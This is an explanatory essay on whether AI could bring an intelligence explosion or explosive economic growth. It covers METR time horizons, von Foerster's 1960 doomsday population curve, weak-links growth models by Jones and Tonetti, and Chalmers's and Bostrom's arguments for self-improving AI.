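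Solomonoff thought his equations would break down before they reached infinity, as equations in science usually do. He still thought research capacity was very likely to grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. He compared the effect to giving people a century of advances, from relativity and cars to fusion bombs and large computers, in a single year.

Moravec built a similar model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). Each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. When a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as it has for computer chips. When computers do the work, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, and speed becomes infinite at a finite date. He later worked out how much faster the machines must get for this to happen. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first,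 successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on times as long as the first, and the total time is infinite. If it is n² times as fast, infinitely many generations take about 1.64 times as long as the first.

In a mailing-list discussion of the model that year, *Re: Hans Moravec*, the programmer Hal Finney objected that knowledge would not keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers would waste effort. Another contributor complained that such exercises reinvented fifty years of economic research. Both had a point, and later models based on Jones's work include the two effects Finney described. These effects make infinity harder to reach but don't rule it out, since r can still be above 1.

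The generation time is a harder obstacle to overcome. In Ord's examples of rounds of improvement, designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving a model's main training run takes months, and rewriting the software that lets a model use tools can take seconds. The shortest rounds improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the model itself changes. AI could greatly shorten the longer rounds, but he thinks it very unlikely that anyone can make them arbitrarily short. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

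### Why the choice of measure matters

There is no agreed measure of A, and the choice of measure can change the shape of the curve. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but the Elo scale is logarithmic in the odds of winning. Measured by those odds, the programs' strength has grown roughly exponentially. Similarly, doubly exponential growth in A is ordinary exponential growth in log A, so a change of scale alone can decide whether progress counts as super-exponential.

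Whether A becomes infinite depends less on the scale. If A passes every finite number by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that any two measures agree about a singularity if each grows without limit whenever the other does. They can disagree when one has a natural maximum.

The mean time between failures is an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. If an AI system makes a mistake in 10% of its working hours, and this share falls by two percentage points a year, its mean time between failures starts at 10 hours, rises to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 hours over the next four years, and is infinite after five. This follows the growth equation exactly, with r = 2 and k = 0.02. Yet the error rate has only fallen in a straight line to zero, and the system may have gained no new abilities. Physicists make a similar distinction for black holes, where early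 equations gave an infinity at the event horizon that turned out to come from the choice of coordinates.

The most widely used measure of general AI progress has a similar weakness. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this "time horizon" measures the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software, and not how long the AI works. An infinite horizon would mean a system never failed at the kinds of task in the test. As Ord notes, such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might do much harder work with much less computing power.

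For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a hyperbolic one. But the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time is equally hard for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A burst of growth in the horizon could therefore come from an easy stretch of the scale.

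Time horizons are also hard to measure on long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only five of them. By May it was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which included longer and more open-ended tasks. In its full title, they add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. This fits Ord's warning that a measure such as the time horizon,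 or even computing efficiency, could rise very fast while other abilities that matter for research lag behind.

### Ceilings and the phases of an explosion

A model that predicts infinity can still be useful before it fails. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) gives the example of population models that describe growth well over a limited period. Ord agrees, and adds that a hyperbola might fit only briefly and still cover an enormous range of capabilities, since most of the growth happens near the end.

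He describes several limits that could stop the growth. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Growth might stop below that level, at the best that one star's energy, silicon chips or neural networks can achieve. It might stop earlier still for lack of training data, or because of flaws in the AI system that began the process. An intelligence explosion, if one happens, therefore need not end in something close to omniscience.

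In the simplest model of a ceiling, growth starts out exponential, but a drag on it grows with the square of A. If the ceiling is 1,000, the drag cancels 1% of the growth when A is 10, half when A is 500 and all of it at 1,000. The result is an S-curve, the shape Modis expects all such trends to follow.

A minimum generation time would slow the process differently, by limiting its growth rate. Suppose the first round takes a year, each later round is 10% shorter, and each raises A by 10%. Without a minimum, A becomes infinite after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, growth becomes exponential after about nine years, with A roughly tripling every year, and at the ten-year mark A is only about 23 times its starting value. The size of each gain doesn't affect when A becomes infinite without the minimum, but it greatly affects how large A gets with one. If each round raised A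 by 50% instead, A would be about 650,000 times its starting value after ten years with the one-month minimum.

Ord considers a sequence like this plausible. At first people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI does more of the work, research rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once research is fully automated and rounds are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. In this account, the super-exponential phase is a transition between two exponentials, so it would be wrong to extend its curve to a date when capability becomes infinite.

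In an interview recorded in July (Wiblin 2026), Ord said that AI improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he takes the possibility seriously. He also warns that growth can be dangerous even if its curve keeps the same shape. If AI did nothing but make research ten times faster, society would have one year to adapt to each decade of progress.

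## Does economic history point to a singularity, and could AI cause one?

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. It stayed close to the real population for about three more decades, then rose far above it. The feedback behind the curve was that more people produced better technology, which in turn supported more people. The curve's failure is relevant to AI because some economists expect AI to restart a version of that feedback.

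### The population curve

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois interested in self-regulating systems. He and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population for dates from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. That assumption gives an S-curve, and it fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues tried the opposite assumption for humans. People can communicate, so a larger population can form better coalitions and face nature almost as a single player. On this view the percentage growth rate rises with the number of people. Fitting that idea to the estimates gave

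N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N approaches infinity. This is the growth equation from the previous section with an exponent r of about 2.01, so doubling the population roughly doubles its percentage growth rate. Each doubling takes about half of the time left before the final date. (The authors printed that fraction as 0.445, but their own formula gives 0.50.)

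The table compares the curve at the start of three years with the approximate number of people alive in each.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve | Time to double on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% a year | 34 years |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% a year | 13.5 years |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% a year | 11 months |

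The curve typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own day, could have predicted the final date to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years and Napoleon within 30. These results show only that one curve fitted the estimates from each period. Nobody counted the world's population in Charlemagne's time, so the early figures are reconstructions by later scholars. The curve also fails when extended far enough back. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as the researchers themselves pointed out.

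### Did the authors mean it?

People still disagree about how seriously to take the date. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, calls the forecast "dead wrong". Javier Birchenall marked the anniversary with a retrospective in *Science*, which had published the original paper. Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, credits Birchenall with recovering the paper's modelling innovation, early successes and final failure, but complains that he missed the joke. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a population that can change its own behaviour.

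Reports from the period support Rocha. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster "does not really believe" people would multiply to infinity, and that he wanted to draw attention to the need for birth control. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level. In 1960 that meant halving the birth rate, to an average of slightly more than two children per family. One suggestion was to tax larger families heavily.

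The exact day was certainly a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the data could not have identified a particular day. The curve was serious work, and von Foerster and his coauthors wrote with apparent confidence that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. But their subtitle makes the prediction conditional on population growing as it had in the last two millennia, and they expected, or at least hoped, that it would not. The outcome therefore does little to discredit them, but it is much stronger evidence against the view that a trend that has lasted two thousand years will probably continue.

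### Why the population stopped following the curve

Feedback between population and technology produces such a curve. Everyone can use a good idea once somebody has had it, so if each person is equally likely to come up with a useful improvement, a population ten times as large improves its technology ten times as fast. Better technology lets the land feed more people, and the population grows until it reaches the new limit. As a result, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. If 300 million people increase by 0.15% a year, 3 billion will increase by 1.5% a year.

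The second link broke. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as von Foerster's paper came out, and the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960 (Shendruk 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Von Foerster's paper had called for a cut of about that size.

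The break took decades to become visible in the population total. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway between the paper and its doomsday, the population was ahead of the formula. It had been slightly above the curve in 1960, and record growth in the following years kept it there. The break was visible much earlier in the growth rate. The curve required the rate to double from 1.5% in 1960 to 3% in 1994, but the real rate stopped rising within about a decade of publication. A rising growth rate is therefore a better test for a hyperbola in economic data than a match between the total and the curve, which can last for a generation after the mechanism has failed.

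Rising incomes, the usual explanation for falling fertility, can't fully explain it, because the recent fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, as Fernández-Villaverde points out in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026). He and Patrick Norrick attribute the fall to modern life more broadly, which makes it easy to have no children and harder to have a third. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reported in September that humanity is now probably having too few children to replace itself, which had never happened before, even in wars or pandemics.

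Physicists have since treated hyperbolic growth as one phase among several. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) describe 12,000 years of population growth with a single equation borrowed from the study of disordered materials. Von Foerster's formula, ordinary exponential growth and the S-curve are all limiting cases of it. An equation that covers all three can describe the past well, but forecasting still requires an explanation of why one phase gave way to the next.

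The first link, from people to ideas, still works, but it has not produced accelerating growth in the countries with the most advanced technology. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, stresses how steadily average income in the United States has grown, at about 2% a year for 150 years. In those years Americans adopted electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet, and none of these changed the long-run rate. Perhaps the country needed all of them to keep growing at 2%.

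World population and American income measure different things, so the two records do not contradict each other. For most of history, better technology mainly led to more people, and population growth sped up. Once families stopped having more children as their incomes rose, technology raised incomes instead, at a roughly constant percentage rate. History therefore supports the idea that feedback between people and ideas can accelerate growth for a very long time, but it gives no reason to expect more acceleration unless something other than population growth turns extra income into more ideas.

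### How AI could restart the feedback

AI might replace that link, because a company can use its profits to buy more AI workers without waiting for anyone to be born and educated. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in *1960* (2019), an essay on von Foerster's curve. He suggested that machinery partly made up for slower population growth during the Industrial Revolution, but that turning people into researchers became slower. AI could revive the feedback by turning money directly into researchers. Alexander opens by calling the essay "very speculative" and crediting most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano (Alexander, 2019; SSC Podcast, 2019).

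Economists express the same idea through returns to scale. If a country doubles its factories and workers but uses the same technology, it can expect to double its output. If it also improves its technology, output more than doubles, because every factory can use the same new idea. An economy that can expand all three at once therefore has increasing returns. A modern economy can use its output to build factories and fund research, but not to add people, so the number of workers limits growth. If AI can do the work, the economy can use its output to expand labor too, which would remove that limit.

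A simple calculation shows how strongly this could affect growth. Suppose equipment, meaning machines and software, does every kind of work, and every $2.50 worth of it produces $1 of output a year. The owners reinvest 20% of output, and 5% of the equipment wears out each year. New equipment then adds 8% to the stock and wear removes 5%, so the stock grows by 3% a year, and so does output. If better technology doubles what each piece of equipment produces, new equipment adds 16% and growth rises to 11%. A second doubling raises growth to 27%, and a third to 59%. That is well above the threshold for explosive economic growth, which means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in less than three years.

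In today's economy, there are soon too few people to operate extra machines, so doubling the machines' quality does not have this effect. The calculation also doesn't specify how quickly technology improves. The model can reach a mathematical singularity if a growing economy spends more on research and each discovery speeds up the next enough. Growth can instead settle at a high but finite rate if discoveries become much harder to find.

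Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, identify three ways in which AI could raise growth about tenfold: AI labour could bring back increasing returns, as described above; the AI workforce could expand very quickly; and automating many tasks within a short period could cause a large jump in output. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation that slows the process, bottlenecks in production, limits on how quickly land, energy and equipment can expand, and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. They think none of these decisively rules out explosive growth, but that nobody should be highly confident it will happen.

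Earlier economic work reached a similar position. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. The paper also lists Davidson (2021) among several later analyses that take this possibility seriously. Full automation is an important condition because, in the 2019 model, a few tasks that resist automation could hold everything else back.

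### Why free work may not make an economy rich

A hypothetical bakery has five bakers, who each make 100 loaves a day, and five drivers, who each deliver 100, so customers receive 500 loaves a day. A machine then takes over the baking and can make any number of loaves for free. Customers still receive 500, because the drivers can't deliver any more. If the bakers all become drivers, deliveries rise to 1,000, so output only doubles even though half of the work has become free and infinitely fast.

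The same holds for a whole economy if it needs every task in fixed proportions. If tasks that make up half of all costs become free, output can at most double, and only after the workers and equipment that did them move to the remaining tasks. If those tasks make up 90% of costs, output can rise at most tenfold. Output becomes infinite only when every task is free.

Real economies are more flexible than the bakery. Customers might collect their own bread if it were cheap enough. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the bakery σ is 0. If σ is 1 or more, an infinite amount of one task is enough to make output infinite. If σ is below 1, the remaining tasks always limit output, and Jones and Tonetti call them "weak links". The name recalls the space shuttle Challenger, an extremely advanced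 machine that was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold.

Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for the effect of making some tasks free. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

This assumes the remaining tasks keep the same people and equipment. If everyone whose work became free moved into the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

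| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.3, and freed workers and equipment move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| All cognitive labour (33%) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Half of everything (50%) | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 | 72 |

With Jones and Tonetti's main estimate of σ, 0.3, infinitely productive software would make the country about 1% richer. Their more ambitious case covers everything a remote worker could do with a computer, which they take to be half of all paid labour, or a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in all these tasks would raise output by only about 19% if the displaced office workers stayed idle. If they all found equally productive work in the remaining tasks, the gain would be closer to 80%. How much AI could add therefore depends heavily on whether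 displaced workers can change occupations, for example from accountant to electrician, and on how long that takes.

It also depends on σ, and economists use different values for it. In the knife-edge argument described earlier, Quiggin guessed that the elasticity for computing was slightly above one, so that its share of spending would grow. Jones and Tonetti's figure of 0.3 is for substitution between tasks in general, and it implies that anything that becomes cheap enough shrinks as a share of spending. The history of computers since the 1970s fits their view better. Jones points out that desktop computer users now have 100 million times as many transistors as they could have had then, but are plainly not 100 million times more productive. Computers can process a matrix of numbers almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to process and what hypothesis to test.

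Even a limited gain can produce explosive growth for a while if it comes quickly. An 80% rise in output adds about 2% a year if it is spread over thirty years, but more than 20% a year if it happens in three. This is the third of Erdil and Besiroglu's routes, and weak links do not rule it out, though growth would fall back once the jump was over.

### Putting dates on the bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti then asked how fast the weak links might disappear. They first estimated that machines performed 33% of the tasks in the American private economy in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On individual tasks, machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they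 had, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then.

These estimates rest on what the two economists call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each period. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. If σ is lowered to 0.1, the lost productivity growth falls from 87% to 57%. The direction of the result seems believable, but its size is uncertain.

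To model future growth, they assumed that automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. In the model, ideas also get harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research spending. In their main version, the same doubling makes machines about 17 times as productive but people only about 1.4 times as productive. If machines do all the work, output rises more than eightfold, the research budget rises with it, and progress accelerates. If people must still do some essential task, output eventually depends on how fast they improve at it. The research budget then falls short of the eightfold increase needed, and growth slows.

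Jones and Tonetti ran the model with two assumptions about machines. In the first, AI continues the pattern of the private economy since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and by 2060 incomes are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. For about 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines will eventually do everything or 3% of tasks will always need people. After that, growth explodes if automation is full, but falls to about 0.5% a year, slower than today, if some tasks always need people.

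In the second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people has grown by 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential task always needs people, income becomes infinite before 2060. This mathematical singularity comes not long after Kurzweil's date, even though the model was designed to show how weak links restrain growth. The model must fail before income becomes infinite, but for years beforehand its economy grows far faster than any in history.

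This version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the American average, so its growth is too fast from the outset. But it could understate later growth, because it assumes that machines improve only as fast as the computer industry has managed in the past. If AI learned to do a large part of the remaining work within a few years, weak links would disappear faster than in either version. Both versions also assume that the population grows by 1% a year. If people had too few children to replace themselves, there would be fewer people for the tasks that only people can do, which would make the remaining bottlenecks tighter.

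The results also depend on estimates that are still changing. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026) summarises a February talk in which Jones and Tonetti put the machines' advantage at 5 points a year. In their March draft, they warn that the numbers may change again.

### What economists forecast

Most economists who have published estimates expect AI to have a modest effect on growth over the next decade. At the low end, as Jones and Tonetti report, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the choices behind that figure and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Both estimates are far below explosive growth. After ten years, the economy would be at most 1% larger than without AI under the first estimate, and about 7% larger under the second.

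More recent work predicts that AI will affect output slowly, even though AI itself may advance very quickly. In 2025 Benjamin Jones extended the bottleneck argument to research, suggesting that even automating research and development might raise growth less than people expect. In the Conversable Economist post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* drew the same lesson from Charles Jones's article in the journal's summer issue. Energy, land, organisations and politics will not change as fast as software. He also thought that better health might matter more to people than any increase in output, since AI could speed up research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's.

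People who expect rapid progress in AI often find these forecasts baffling. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to bottlenecks, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blogger's reply to Charles Jones after hearing him speak, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The table compares the main figures. They measure slightly different things, but the gaps between them are far too large to be explained by differences in definition.

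| Forecast | Growth or effect on growth | When |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Adds under 0.1 points a year to productivity growth | Next decade |
| Aghion and Bunel | Adds 0.7 points a year to productivity growth | Next decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues | 2.5% a year | 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers | Almost 10% a year | 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year | 2040 |

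The disagreement is mostly about how soon machines can do the last few essential tasks, and less about how growth works once they can. Jones and Tonetti list tasks likely to need people for at least several decades, including helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. An economist who thinks robots will do these things by 2035 could put that date into a weak-links model and get explosive growth. The forecasts for the next decade are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI could replace nearly all human labour, because most of them assume it will not.

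Jones points out that bottlenecks, or weak links, delay the benefits of AI but may bring its harms forward, because breaking one link can be enough to cause a disaster. An AI system that was superhuman only at software could add little to total output, yet someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Slow economic growth would therefore not show that AI was still too weak to be dangerous.

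The two versions of Jones and Tonetti's model should soon be easy to tell apart, because in 2030 income per person is still growing at close to 2% a year in one and at more than 6% in the other. The American economy has never sustained the faster rate over the long run.

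## Do the philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion succeed?

Economic models of explosive growth take very capable machines as given. Two philosophers have tried to show that such machines will come and will build far better ones. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned Good's short passage about ultraintelligent machines into a step-by-step argument. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* added an equation for the speed of improvement. Their arguments show that an explosion could happen, but not that it is likely, because both assume that improving AI will not get harder too quickly as AI gets better.

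### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers wanted sceptics to have to say exactly which step they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

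It follows that there will be AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest would be a defeater.

Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders about it must live on such a planet, so its evolution here doesn't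 show that it is easy to produce. In his reply to 26 commentaries, which is also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers agreed that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role.

In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat more likely than not, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. Many forecasters now expect it around 2030, through machine learning rather than brain simulation. Thorstad is willing to grant this premise for the sake of argument.

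The second premise requires that people build the first AI by a method they can extend. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has the same limitation, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Developers can extend machine learning by improving the learning algorithm or training the system for longer. The premise would also fail if human intelligence were the highest possible, or the highest that humans can build. Chalmers finds both unlikely, and nothing about machine learning suggests that it must stop exactly at the human level.

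### Does each machine build a better one?

The third premise contains Good's feedback loop. Suppose people build a machine that is 10% more intelligent than they are, and each machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent than itself. The series then never ends, and the 49th machine is over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent machines rises at least in proportion.

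The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller gains may approach a limit. The table shows how much this objection depends on how fast the gains shrink.

| Gain from one machine to the next | Total rise if the series never ends | Machines needed for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | No limit | 49 |
| 10% at first, each gain 1% smaller than the last (10%, 9.9%, 9.8%) | About 17,000 times | 65 |
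| 10% at first, each gain a tenth smaller (10%, 9%, 8.1%) | 2.7 times | Never |
| 10% at first, each gain half the last (10%, 5%, 2.5%) | 1.2 times | Never |

Returns diminish in each of the last three rows, but in the first of these the machines still become thousands of times as intelligent as their makers. Chalmers therefore needs the thesis to hold only roughly, for one type of machine, over perhaps a hundred generations.

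David Chalmers offers little evidence that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His main example compares Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with an average person. He suggests that a relatively small difference in their ability to design things led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that a single comparison from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is no evidence about later generations. He adds that Turing may have had contemporaries who were more intelligent but could not have designed a computer, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence.

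Chalmers anticipated the second objection and restated his argument without the concept of intelligence. This version applies to any ability that helps a system build others with more of it, provided that other important abilities improve too. Programming might be one such ability. But the Turing example doesn't support this version either because, as Thorstad points out, Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything.

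Chalmers later said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on the proportionality thesis, since his case might largely depend on it. He also reported a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a "superteacher" is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, superteachers would train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and brains can only learn so much. Good's argument has the same form, so supporters need evidence that designing AI is different from teaching. One difference is that developers can give a machine more hardware, but teachers can't enlarge a pupil's brain.

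### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom replaced the chain of machines with a rate:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort each unit of improvement takes. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, treats the equation as true by definition, so the dispute is about how the two quantities change. Bostrom expected effort to rise as AI approached the human level and attracted money and researchers. He thought it would rise even faster after what he called the crossover, when the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

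To illustrate, he supposed that a constant outside effort, c, doubles a system's intelligence, I, every 18 months. Each doubling adds more units than the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to 1/I. After the crossover the system adds its own effort, which equals its intelligence, and the equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + I)I

In Bostrom's illustration, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months (more exactly, 17.97), and becomes infinite at 18 months. He said physical limits would stop the process before that point.

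The speed comes mainly from falling recalcitrance. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, the information scientist Benthall (2017) considered what would happen if recalcitrance rose with intelligence instead. A system might find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer and longer for the rest. All three cases in the table start at the crossover, with the same effort and recalcitrance.

| Effort needed for each further unit of intelligence | First doubling | Thousandfold rise | Infinite |
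|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (Bostrom's illustration) | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months | 18 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | About 13 years | Never |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence (Benthall) | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years | Never |

The three cases look similar for the first year, but their outcomes differ greatly. In the last case, growth eventually becomes linear.

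Bostrom gave several reasons to expect that a machine near the human level would be easy to improve. A machine that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at computer speed, could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Its owners could also buy it thousands of times more hardware. A contributor to the reading group doubted that these easy gains would remain, since developers would surely have used them to reach the human level. Events have supported this objection. Developers trained language models on much of the internet's text, using very expensive hardware, long before any model could do everything a person can.

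The crossover may also be further away than it looks. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their working time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence was more likely to take minutes, days, months or years than decades. His reasons justify taking that possibility seriously but don't show that it is the most likely one.

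### The burden of proof

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow as fast as these arguments require. The first is that extraordinary claims, by which he means claims that are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence for them, require extraordinary evidence. One such claim is that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth will leave machines as far above us as we are above mice. It isn't enough to show that such growth is possible or to offer a few suggestive considerations.

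A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, replied that growth over human history looks hyperbolic, so it is hardly extraordinary to expect the pattern to continue. This argument is now much less persuasive, because population growth stopped following the pattern in the 1960s and income in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate.

It is more effective to ask which claim is extraordinary. The claim that a machine will, within months, surpass Einstein by as much as Einstein surpasses a mouse surely is. The claim that AI research might run several times faster for a year or two once machines can do it is much less so. The burden of proof also concerns how confident people should be in a claim, and they can have good reason to study something they think improbable. Chalmers suggested that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a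 hundred people study it carefully.

### Ideas become harder to find

The second reason, that good ideas become harder to find, is the most important because it bears directly on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and harder to catch. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

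His main example is the computer chip. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They measure research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. In their 2017 working paper, chip density grows by a steady 35% or so a year while research productivity falls by 6.8% a year. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

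Thorstad thinks machines could not escape this trend by being better researchers, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research. He is right about the easy discoveries, but supporters of an explosion can accept that point. When AI systems do the research, better AI also increases research effort. The commenter on *Summary* pointed out that progress can then accelerate even though each doubling is harder than the last, as long as effort grows faster than difficulty.

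The chip figures show how this could work. The number of researchers grew eighteenfold over about 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the one before. If each doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers that a chip could run, research effort would double each time, though only 15% more was needed. After ten doublings, about a thousand times as many AI researchers would be available, while the next doubling would need only about four times as much research as the first.

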